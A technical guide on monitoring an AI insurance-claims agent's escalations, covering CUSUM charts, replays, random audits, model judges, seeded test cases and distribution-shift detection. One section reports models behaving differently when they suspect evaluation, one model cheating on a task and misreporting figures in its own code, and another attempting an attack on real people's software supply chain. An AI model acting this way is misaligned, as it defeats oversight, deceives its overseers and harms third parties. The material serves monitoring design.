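A chart of the total rate would not show these changes, because the effects of the new caseload and the agent's new behaviour cancel. But the agent now settles 2,980 unusual claims a week on its own, up from 1,200. If it had kept its old escalation rates, it would have escalated 19% of the new caseload. The behaviour effect is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 0.45 percentage points if claims are independent.

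Without the averages in Kitagawa's formulas, the size of each effect depends on which change the operator applies first. Changing the mix first, at the old rates, gives a mix effect of +7 points and a behaviour effect of −7. Changing the rates first gives +4.5 and −4.5. Kitagawa's figures are halfway between these. No method is uniquely correct, so an operator should use the same one every time.

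Kireyev measured a similar rate, how often GPT-4-Turbo refused prompts. In a sample chosen to include many risky prompts, it rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. A model update couldn't have caused the rise, because the logs show a single fixed version. Kireyev attributes it to the content and riskiness of the prompts. Once the analysis included these, adding the date made almost no difference to how well it predicted refusals. An operator who saw only the rate might have concluded that the model had become much more cautious.

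In this decomposition, coarse categories can make a change in the mix of cases look like a change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose half of the insurer's unusual claims were disputes, which the agent escalated 70% of the time, and the rest were claims with foreign documents, which it escalated 10% of the time. That gives the 40% in the table. If disputes then fell to 25.8% of unusual claims, the escalation rate for unusual claims would fall to 25.5% without any change in the agent. Finer categories would reveal this, but each would contain fewer cases, so its escalation rate would vary more by chance.

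One fixed classifier should label the cases from both periods. If the agent labels its own cases, a new model may classify more of them as unusual, and the mix of cases will appear to have changed even if it hasn't.

### Risk-adjusted CUSUM

Hospitals have a similar problem when they compare surgeons, because a surgeon who operates on the sickest patients usually has more deaths than an equally good colleague. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) developed a CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's risk. They tested it on 6,994 heart operations performed at a British centre between 1992 and 1998.

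The researchers estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, using the first two years of data and information available before the operation. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86% and determined how far the chart moved after each operation. The death of one of the lowest-risk patients added 0.67, while the death of a much sicker patient might add 0.26. The low-risk patient's survival subtracted only 0.024, because it was likely, while the sicker patient's survival subtracted 0.43.

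The adjustment changed two conclusions. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in early 1995 that they were doing unusually well. The signal disappeared after risk adjustment because the trainees had been given easier cases. An unadjusted chart also signalled that an experienced surgeon was doing worse than his or her peers, but the adjusted chart didn't. The results were also distorted in a way that will be familiar to anyone who monitors agents, because when a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's.

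An operator can apply the method to escalations by using past cases to predict e, the chance that the agent as it was would escalate a given case. To detect a change that multiplies the odds of escalation by g, each case then adds the following score to the CUSUM:

- If the agent escalates: ln(g / (1 − e + ge))
- If it handles the case alone: ln(1 / (1 − e + ge))

For the claims agent, setting g = 0.5 tests for a halving of the odds of escalation. A routine claim has a predicted 5% chance of escalation, so it adds 0.025 if the agent keeps it and subtracts 0.67 if the agent escalates it. An unusual claim, at 40%, adds 0.22 or subtracts 0.47. Keeping an unusual claim is therefore about nine times as strong a sign of under-escalation as keeping a routine one.

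*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when a language model can stop reasoning, gives h = ln γ as a limit that guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. For an average of ten years before a false alarm, the insurer needs γ = 5.2 million claims, so h is about 15.5. After the changes in the table above, the average score would be about 0.021 per claim, and the chart would signal after roughly 730 claims, or about half a day, even though the total escalation rate stays at 12%.

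The guarantee is very cautious. Steiner and colleagues used a limit of 4.5, which guarantees an average of only 90 operations before a false alarm. They calculated the actual average for their patients as about 9,600, or nine years of surgery. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take an average of 215 operations to signal. A simpler chart that added up the differences between actual and expected deaths would take 485, with the same rate of false alarms.

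These methods all depend on accurate predictions. As *The monitoring and improvement of surgical outcome quality* (2015) explains, risk-adjusted methods detect departures from the risk model, so an inaccurate model can cause a signal by itself. For instance, if storm claims are new, a model trained on last year's claims has no data for predicting how often the agent would have escalated them.

An operator should also leave the agent's own confidence score out of the risk model. Steiner and colleagues' patient score left out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the arteries, partly because surgeons could exaggerate these and make their own results look better than predicted. Similarly, if the agent becomes overconfident, a model that uses its confidence will predict fewer escalations, so a drop in escalations will look expected on the chart.

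The risk model should also stay fixed during monitoring. Steiner and colleagues warn that an earlier scheme, which kept updating its estimate of acceptable performance, could miss small, gradual changes. The rolling baselines that AWS recommends have the same weakness.

### Replaying the same cases

The operator can hold the cases constant more directly by running the old and new agents on the same set of past cases, with the documents and data that were available at the time. Any difference beyond random variation must then come from the agent or its setup.

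Suppose the insurer replays 1,000 claims.

| | New agent escalates | New agent handles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent escalates | 85 | 35 |
| Old agent handles alone | 10 | 870 |

The rate falls from 12% to 9.5%. With two separate samples of 1,000 claims each, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, and a fall of 2.5 points could easily be luck. Because both agents saw the same claims, only the 45 on which they disagreed affect the difference, and the standard error is 0.67 points. The replay also gives the operator a short list of claims to read, starting with the 35 that the new agent stopped escalating.

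Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run per case isn't enough to tell whether the agent has changed. In Kireyev's logs, one prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo refused it nine times and complied once. If an agent escalates a case 90% of the time, two runs of the same agent will disagree about it 18% of the time. Operators should run each case several times and compare the old agent's runs with each other to see how often they disagree when nothing has changed.

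*PRISM* (2026) describes a system for testing enterprise chat agents that runs all its tests every day against the prompt in use. This can catch a change within 24 hours, including an unannounced change by the model's provider. If a test that previously passed now fails, PRISM counts this as a sign of drift and drafts a repaired prompt for the operator to review. This rule may be too sensitive for an agent with random outputs. If an unchanged agent passed each of 100 tests 99% of the time, at least one test would fail on 63% of days.

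A replay can also measure the effect of case mix without sorting cases into categories. The operator runs the old agent on this month's cases and compares the result with its rate on last month's. The difference is due to the cases, and the rest of the total change is due to the agent. This requires access to the old agent, which the provider may have withdrawn, so it is worth running the comparison before switching. An old frozen set alone isn't enough, because it can't show how either agent handles new kinds of case.

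Replays are least reliable for agents that use many tools or have long conversations. If the new agent searches a database that the old one ignored, the recording contains no result to give it. The live database may return information that didn't exist when the case arrived, and an agent with access to a live payment system could send real money. Customers' replies are even harder to reproduce, because nobody knows how a customer would have answered a question that the old agent didn't ask. The operator can use another language model to play the customer, but a simulated customer may be more patient or articulate than a real one. If it is more patient, an agent that escalates when customers become frustrated will escalate too rarely in the test.

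When these gaps matter, the operator can keep the old agent running on a small random share of live cases, as long as it is still safe to use. Both agents then face the same mix of cases, the same tools and real customers. If the insurer sent 5% of claims to the old agent for four weeks, it would have 2,000 claims to compare with the new agent's 38,000, and the difference in escalation rates would have a standard error of about 0.75 points. The insurer would do better to assign each customer, rather than each claim, to one agent, so that nobody has to deal with both. The standard error would then need to allow for customers who file more than one claim.

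## Checking the cases the agent did not hand over

Running the old and new agents on the same claims can show that the new one escalates fewer of them, but not whether it should. To find that out, someone has to check the claims it settled itself. Reviewers see only the 800 claims a week that the agent escalates, not the 9,200 it settles, so the operator can calculate escalation precision from the review queue but not recall.

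### Selective labels and verification bias

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Anyone testing whether an algorithm would decide better therefore has outcomes only for the defendants judges chose to release, who aren't a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains more generally that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

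One response is to give more weight to known cases that resemble the unknown ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard adjustments for selection often fail here, even if the data include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if an agent escalates only claims that score below a fixed threshold of 0.80, reviewers never see a claim that scored 0.95, so they have no known cases like it to give more weight to.

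Unlike the court, the insurer can open the file of a settled claim and check whether a person should have decided it.

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors often order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only for patients whose screening test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

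| Screening result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated disease in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the screening test caught 50 of 55 cases of disease, a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 91%. But most patients with abnormal results had a biopsy, while only a tenth of those with normal results did. The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that unchecked patients have the disease as often as checked patients with the same test result. With this correction, the test caught an estimated 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

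Precision is easier to estimate. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the screening result, but not if doctors also consider other information. So the insurer's estimate of precision is sound if people review every escalated claim or a random sample of them, but not if they skip the ones that look simple.

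Even the corrected sensitivity is unreliable when checks find few missed cases, and the number found matters more than the number of cases in the log. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one diseased patient among the 40 with normal results instead of two would raise the estimate from 77% to 87%. They also describe a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, when finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a large heart study that found 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have moved the estimate of 65% by only about three points.

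### Drawing and checking the sample

An audit sample gives every claim the agent handled alone a known chance of being checked. The insurer could run one as follows.

1. Draw claims at random from the full log after the agent has settled them. If a manager picks claims that look interesting, nobody can say how many others each one represents.
2. Reconstruct each claim as it stood when the agent made its decision, leaving out anything that happened later.
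3. Remove the agent's decision and mix in some escalated claims. If the agent kept every claim in the pile, hiding its decision achieves nothing.
4. Ask the reviewer whether a person should have decided the claim, not whether the agent's answer was right.
5. Ask a second reviewer to check every claim that the first one flags, along with a random portion of the rest.

Mixing escalated and settled claims in one pile also helps reviewers check both equally carefully. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An insurer would make the same mistake if specialists spent an hour on each escalated claim while a junior employee skimmed the settled ones.

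The second reviewer matters because missed escalations are rare. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of the claims that were fine, an audit of 300 will contain about six false findings, which could outnumber the real ones. Checking only the flagged claims would remove false findings but never add any that the first reviewer overlooked, which is why some of the others need a second look too. (Reviewers have lapses of their own, especially when tired.)

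### How many claims to check

If the claims agent's escalation rate fell to 8% because fewer claims need a human, the agent misses 107 of those claims a week. It misses 250 if the rate fell because it cut needless escalations, and 650 if the rate fell because its recall dropped. A random sample of 300 from the 9,200 claims it kept would contain about 3.5, 8 or 21 missed escalations. The number in the sample will vary by chance, so the insurer needs a cut-off for choosing between any two explanations.

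| Explanations compared | Expected findings | Choose the second if the audit finds at least | Chance of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier caseload or lower recall | 3.5 or 21 | 10 | Under 1% either way |
| Fewer needless escalations or lower recall | 8 or 21 | 14 | About 4% either way |
| Easier caseload or fewer needless escalations | 3.5 or 8 | 6 | 14% if the first is true, 17% if the second is |

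The insurer would have to check around 800 claims to reduce the errors in the last row to about 5%. It doesn't need to, because the review queue already separates those two explanations, with precision of 40% under one and 94% under the other. The queue can barely separate the pair at 40% and 44%, but the audit separates that pair best. Together, the queue and a sample of 300 can distinguish all three explanations. If checking a settled claim takes about as long as reviewing an escalated one, the audit also takes less time than the insurer has just saved, since reviewers now receive 400 fewer escalations a week.

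Suppose the audit finds 21 missed escalations, or 7% of the sample. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. For all 9,200 claims, that means about 640 missed escalations a week, with an interval of 425 to 960. If the queue contained 350 needed escalations, then

recall = needed / (needed + missed) = 350 / (350 + 640) ≈ 35%

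with a range of about 27% to 45%. This is imprecise, but it rules out the 75% recall that the agent had before. It does so only because the insurer knew the earlier figure. An operator who runs its first audit after the rate has moved learns what recall is now, but not whether it has changed, so audits need to start before anything looks wrong.

The insurer needs a larger sample to detect a mix of explanations. If both recall and needless escalations fell, so that the agent missed 425 claims a week, a sample of 300 would contain about 14 missed claims, between the 8 and 21 in the table. Reliably telling 425 missed claims from 250 takes a sample of about 1,000. The insurer could reach that by auditing 250 claims a week and pooling four weeks, but the answer would take longer.

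### Zero findings and high-stakes claims

An audit that finds nothing doesn't show that the agent missed nothing. If the agent missed a share m of the claims it kept, a sample of n claims would contain no misses with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

upper 95% limit on m ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 claims finds no missed escalations, the agent could still be missing up to 1% of the claims it keeps, or 92 a week. If the queue contained 320 needed escalations that week, recall would be at least about 78%, which is good but well below the 100% you would get by assuming the agent missed none. Smaller audits offer little reassurance, because a sample of 30 would contain no missed escalations 11% of the time even if the agent were missing 650 a week.

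In a simple random sample, most of the claims checked are also ones where a mistake would do little harm. Suppose 500 of the 9,200 settled claims are for large sums. A random sample of 300 would include only about 16 of them. The insurer could instead check 150 large claims and 150 small ones, then weight each group's results by the number of settled claims in that group.

| | Settled by agent | Checked | Missed escalations found | Estimated missed per week |
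|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 8,700 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 174 |
| Large claims | 500 | 150 | 18 (12%) | 60 |
| Total | 9,200 | 300 | 21 | 234 |

Without the weights, 21 missed escalations in a sample of 300 would give an estimate of 644 a week, and recall would appear to have collapsed. The correct estimate is 234. Oversampling large claims is usually worth it. It raises the standard error of the weekly total from 84 claims to about 100, but lowers the standard error of the miss rate for large claims from about 8 percentage points to less than 3.

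In the same way, the insurer can oversample claims that scored just above the threshold, since the agent was least sure about these. The insurer should still check some of the claims with the highest scores, because if the agent has become overconfident, some of its worst decisions will be among them.

### A second model as judge

Human reviewers are expensive, so operators may want another language model to read every case the agent settled and judge whether it should have escalated. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) measured how well models do this. Its escalation task comes from 371 customer-support dialogues labelled by people. Under the task's policy, an agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved issue at least three times, in any wording. The model has to judge whether the agent's last reply followed that policy.

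| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, plain prompt | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plain prompt | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 78% |
| GPT-5.5, with high reasoning effort | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running a SCOPE program | 91% |

A SCOPE program breaks the policy into narrow questions for a cheap model to answer and combines the answers with ordinary code. This made a cheap model about as accurate as the best expensive one. The program also records which answer led to each verdict. Judges can be inconsistent as well as wrong. On a different task, matching a user's message to items on a financial dashboard, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37% of the examples, compared with 5–7% for two models running SCOPE programs.

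Many reasons for escalating are less clear-cut than a count of repeated requests. In the NatWest bank study *Helping Customers in Distress*, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts 79–92% of the time on criteria such as compliance and factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. These were yes-or-no ratings, so random guessing would have agreed half the time. If the agent is supposed to hand over distressed customers, an automated judge may be least reliable on the judgment the operator needs it to make.

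When missed escalations are rare, even a judge with 90% accuracy will also flag mostly claims that were fine. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of the claims that needed a human and 90% of those that didn't. If the agent missed 250 claims, the judge would flag 225 of them, plus 895 that were fine. If the agent missed 107 claims, the judge would flag about 1,010 in total, and if it missed 650, about 1,440. Missed escalations would be six times as common, but flags would increase by only 43%. A small change in how readily the judge flags claims could hide that difference.

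The insurer would do better to use the judge to sort claims for the human audit. If the agent missed 250 claims, about 20% of flagged claims would be real misses, compared with 0.3% of the others. By checking 100 flagged and 200 unflagged claims and weighting the results, the insurer would reduce the standard error of its estimate from 86 claims to about 55, with no extra human work. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is poor, because people check both groups, but a poor judge would make it less precise. A judge built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes and leave many misses unflagged.

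### Complaints, reversals and seeded cases

Complaints and reversed decisions are easy to collect and sometimes reveal serious mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how often the agent misses escalations. Customers who were overpaid rarely complain, others don't realise anything went wrong, and an appeal can take months. If 5% of missed escalations lead to a complaint, 250 misses produce about 12 complaints, and a simpler complaint form could double that number even if the agent hadn't changed. The insurer should investigate these claims separately and keep them out of the random sample, because they would make missed escalations look more common than they are.

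A seeded case is a test case that the operator places in live traffic, already knowing the right decision. The operator can make every seed a case that needs a human, so seeding takes fewer cases than a random audit. With 20 seeds, an agent with 75% recall would escalate about 15 and an agent with 35% recall about 7. If the operator took 12 or more escalations as a sign of good recall, it would misjudge either agent at most about 4% of the time. The random audit needed 300 claims for similar certainty.

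However, seeds measure recall only on the kinds of cases somebody thought to write. NatWest's handoff recall of over 90% came from tests with a set of trigger phrases, and a distressed customer might not use any of them. The operator also has to prevent fictional claims from triggering real payments and leave seeds out of the escalation rate. Adding 100 seeds to the insurer's 10,000 weekly claims would otherwise raise a 12% rate to about 12.6%.

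### Whether agents recognise the tests

A more serious objection to seeded cases is that the agent may notice them and behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and these tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

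Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the effect directly on one task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative.

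In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite bias. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, which is close to the decision to escalate. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Recall on seeded cases could therefore be higher or lower than recall on real ones, and an operator can't find out which by adding more seeds.

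Random audits of real traffic largely avoid the problem. The insurer draws its sample after the agent has acted, so the agent can't tell which claims will be audited. An agent that knows about the audits might behave more carefully, but it would have to do so on every claim, which is what the insurer wants.

Real traffic also looks less like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The real conversations it mislabelled tended to involve users informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. When the model generated a new final reply to real conversations, 5.1% were labelled as evaluations. This suggests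 that operators should adapt seeds from real past cases instead of inventing them, although the evidence comes from chat and not from agents settling claims.

Realistic seeds are harder to make when the agent uses tools. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the results of tool calls, then asked another model to pick the real run from a pair. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original conversation, the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. An insurer's seeds would similarly need believable customer records and payment histories.

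Agents can make the reverse mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated an incident in which the model had tried to attack real people's software supply chain, and found that it often reasoned as if those people were part of a test. A random audit can still catch this mistake, because the case is real and stays in the pool the insurer samples from.

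Misleading records can still undermine the audit. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code. The operator can't count on a second model to notice such errors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some properties that monitors depend on are weakening faster than the researchers expected. Human reviewers should therefore work from the customer's original documents and the payment system's log, not the agent's summary of the claim.

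## When unfamiliar cases arrive

Reviewers may find more mistakes in settled claims even though nobody has changed the agent, because the claims coming in are different. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. An agent ought to be less confident about unfamiliar claims and escalate more of them, which would make the escalation rate a warning that needs no extra checks. Whether the rate rises depends on what has changed in the claims and how that affects the agent's confidence.

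### Inputs, outcomes and right answers

As long as the model, prompt and threshold t stay fixed, the escalation rate P(c(x) < t) depends only on which cases x arrive. Here x is everything the agent sees about a case, such as the claim form, the photos and the customer's messages. The formula doesn't include the right decision, so the rate can change when different cases arrive, but not when the right decision changes for the same cases.

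| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The right decision for a given input | Rises if the agent is less confident about the new inputs, but may stay flat or fall |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is | What cases with each outcome look like | Moves if the agent is more confident about some outcomes than others |
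| Conditional shift | The right decision for a given input | The inputs, in the pure case | None |

A covariate shift can bring new kinds of case or more of an old kind. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) separates the two because they cause different problems. A model trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may have to classify slides from a new hospital. Or the places may all be familiar, but the share of cases from each may change. One model in the paper, which classifies land use from satellite images, was right about 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so a larger share of African images would lower its overall accuracy. The mix decomposition can account for changed shares, but a new kind of case has no earlier escalation rate to compare with.

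A rise in fraud is an example of label shift. Suppose 200 of 10,000 weekly claims are fraudulent, and a warning sign appears in half of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the genuine ones. If the agent escalates every claim with the sign, it hands over 100 fraudulent claims and 98 genuine ones. Fraud then triples to 600 claims but looks the same as before. The agent now hands over 300 fraudulent claims and 94 genuine ones, so the escalation rate rises by about two percentage points. But the number of fraudulent claims without the sign also triples, from 100 to 300, and the agent is just as confident about them as before.

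Policy changes cause conditional shift. If the insurer stops covering flooded basements on July 1, it will still receive the same kinds of claims and photos on July 2. An agent whose instructions still contain the old policy will approve these claims with the same confidence as before. If 300 claims a week are for flooded basements, the agent will make up to 300 new mistakes a week while its escalation rate stays at 12%. An agent that looks up the current policy for each claim is in a better position because the policy is part of x. It may apply the new rule correctly, or become less confident if the rule conflicts with its other instructions.

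### Estimating errors from confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for using confidence as a warning. Its method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates a model's error rate on new cases before anyone has checked them. It requires one set of old cases with known answers.

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 such claims and the agent gets 100 wrong when it has to decide all of them. The insurer sets the ATC threshold at the confidence score that exactly 100 of the claims fall below, say 0.78. A month later, 1,600 of 10,000 new claims score below 0.78, so the estimated error rate has risen from 10% to 16%.

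This is the same kind of count as an escalation rate. If the insurer also used 0.78 as its escalation threshold, the escalation rate would equal the error estimate. However, the 16% is the estimated error rate if the agent decided every claim alone, including those it now hands over. The error rate on the claims it keeps should be lower.

ATC doesn't assume that every low-scoring claim is wrong. It needs two kinds of exception to cancel out:

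estimated error − true error = P(right and below the threshold) − P(wrong and above it)

Perhaps 60 of the 100 old claims that scored below 0.78 were wrong and 40 were right, while another 40 wrong claims scored above 0.78. In the new month, 160 of every 1,000 claims score below 0.78, of which 100 are wrong and 60 are right. If 60 of the higher-scoring claims are also wrong, ATC's estimate of 16% is exact. If 120 of them are wrong, the true error rate is 22%. ATC therefore underestimates the error rate when a shift produces many confident mistakes.

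Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for ATC and for a simpler method that uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. Both methods use confidence scores adjusted on the old data.

| New data | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New collections of ImageNet images | 0.8 | 6.0 |
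| Product reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Non-living things, same kinds as in training | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 |

ATC was more accurate than average confidence on all of these, but its errors were much larger when the images showed new subtypes of familiar classes. An operator facing unfamiliar cases is likely to be in that situation. An estimated rise from 10% to 16% would mean little if the estimate could be off by 11 points.

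### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Better use of confidence cannot remove this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that an operator cannot determine a model's accuracy on new cases using only old cases with known answers and new cases without them. The operator also needs assumptions about how the new cases differ from the old ones, and these must be strong enough to determine the right answers to the new cases.

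Suppose 800 of every 1,000 claims come with receipts. The agent approves those and rejects the rest. It approves 20 fraudulent claims and rejects 80 genuine ones, so its error rate is 10%. The next month, 400 of every 1,000 claims arrive without receipts.

| Reason for the change | Fraudulent claims approved | Genuine claims rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims lack receipts, but fraud is as common as before within each group (covariate shift) | 15 | 160 | 17.5% |
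| Fraud is more common, but fraudulent and genuine claims look as they did before (label shift) | 57 | 56 | 11.3% |
| A flood destroyed 200 honest customers' receipts (conditional shift) | 20 | 280 | 30% |

In all three cases the agent sees 600 claims with receipts and 400 without, so it assigns the same scores and escalates the same number. ATC would produce the same estimate for all three, as would any other method that uses only the incoming claims. To tell the cases apart, the insurer needs outside information, such as a flood warning, or has to check some of the claims.

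The insurer can correct its old error rate if it knows which kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, it weights each old claim by how much more common that type of input has become. Claims without receipts have doubled in frequency, so each counts as two claims, while each claim with a receipt counts as three-quarters of a claim. This gives 2 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 175 errors per 1,000, as in the first row. Under label shift, the weights depend on how much more common fraud has become. Using the correction for one type of shift on the other gives the wrong error rate, even with unlimited data.

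### A detector built on coverage

An operator may settle for knowing that the cases have changed, without estimating the damage. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a detector for this that uses coverage, the share of cases a model would answer itself.

1. Collect a large set of ordinary cases and record the model's confidence in each. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
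2. Choose ten target levels of coverage, spread from 10% to just under 100%.
3. For each target, search for a confidence threshold that gives about that coverage. Then calculate a lower bound b that the true coverage on ordinary cases should exceed with 99% confidence.
4. Take a window of recent cases, such as the last 100, and measure the actual coverage ĉ at each of the ten thresholds.
5. Wherever ĉ is below b, record the shortfall. Average the shortfalls over the ten thresholds, counting zero where there is none:

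V = (1/10) × Σ max(0, b − ĉ)

6. Test whether V is significantly above zero, and raise an alarm if it is.

The storm week from earlier shows how this works with just three thresholds. The bounds come from the 10,000 claims in an ordinary week.

| Threshold | Coverage in an ordinary week | Lower bound | Coverage in the storm week | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97% | 96.5% | 95% | 1.5 |
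| 0.70 | 93% | 92.2% | 88% | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 88% | 87.0% | 80% | 7.0 |

V is about 4.2 points. The calculation uses scores rather than the number of claims handed over, so it would still detect the storm if a fixed quota kept the escalation rate at 12%.

It is useful to check several thresholds because a shift may not affect the one the operator uses. Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave a network 1,000 images from outside its training data and measured coverage, the share of images on which its confidence met a threshold. Coverage stayed above the bound at the 90% target but fell well below it at lower targets, most of all around 40%. An agent that escalates about 10% of its cases might therefore show no change in its escalation rate while its confidence in the other 90% drops.

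The researchers tested the detector on image classifiers, with shifts that included noise, rotation and deliberately misleading images. The table compares the detector with a standard statistical test of whether the distribution of the model's output probabilities has changed. The results are for one of the three networks, when 5% of ordinary windows cause a false alarm.

| Images in the window | Shifted windows missed by the coverage detector | Shifted windows missed by the standard test |
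|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 59% |
| 20 | 47% | 41% |
| 50 | 25% | 42% |
| 100 | 15% | 22% |
| 200 | 16% | 22% |
| 500 | 9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 6% |

The detector's advantage was largest with windows of 50 images and had disappeared by 1,000. An insurer with 10,000 claims a week would fill a window of 1,000 in less than a day, but its 200 water damage claims a week would take five weeks to fill one. The detector is also much faster than the standard test, taking less than a millisecond per window on another network, compared with 95 seconds, when there were a million ordinary cases to compare against.

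Coverage can also fall short by chance in a small window. If the true coverage is still 88%, coverage in a window of 100 ordinary claims will fall below the 87% bound about 31% of the time. The operator should therefore run the detector on many ordinary windows of the same size and set the alarm level from the results, rather than rely on the significance test alone.

A more serious limitation is that V counts only falls in confidence. If unfamiliar claims raise the agent's scores, coverage rises and V stays at zero. The operator could add upper bounds to catch this, but no bound on confidence can detect the flooded-basement problem, in which the scores don't change.

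### When confidence stays high

A model's confidence often falls on unfamiliar cases, but not by enough. Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from another source, such as news articles or trivia. The model was right on 81% of the familiar questions and on between 18% and 48% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the source. It was less confident about the unfamiliar questions, but among answers with a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of those to familiar questions were right, compared with only 45% of those to unfamiliar ones.

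That model's threshold would let through many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. An operator might still conclude that the safeguard was working, because escalations would rise when those questions arrived. The problem arises particularly when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. When Kamath and colleagues tested each kind alone, the model's own confidence ranked its answers about as well as a purpose-built alternative did.

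That alternative was a small second model trained to predict whether an answer was right. It used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included unfamiliar questions, though from a different source than the test questions. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions using the first model's own confidence and 56.1% using the second model. The better system would therefore have the lower escalation rate, 44% instead of 52%, with the same accuracy on the questions it answered.

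Larger shifts can make the problem worse. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared models against a perfect ranking, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a model is right on a share a of all cases and answers a share c, the highest accuracy it can reach on the cases it answers is 100% when c is no larger than a, and a/c otherwise. For example, an agent that is right on 80% of claims and answers 88% of them could be right on at most about 91% of those it answers. If it is right on 84%, the gap is seven points.

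The researchers measured this gap on photos with increasingly severe corruption and on tissue slides from a hospital system missing from the training data. The gap grew as the shifts became more severe. They conclude that declining to answer no longer isolates the easy cases and that models become "over-confidently wrong". That may be right, but the gap can also grow because there are more wrong answers that could be ranked above right ones, even if the model is no worse at ranking. Either way, the agent keeps more wrong answers than it would with a perfect ranking.

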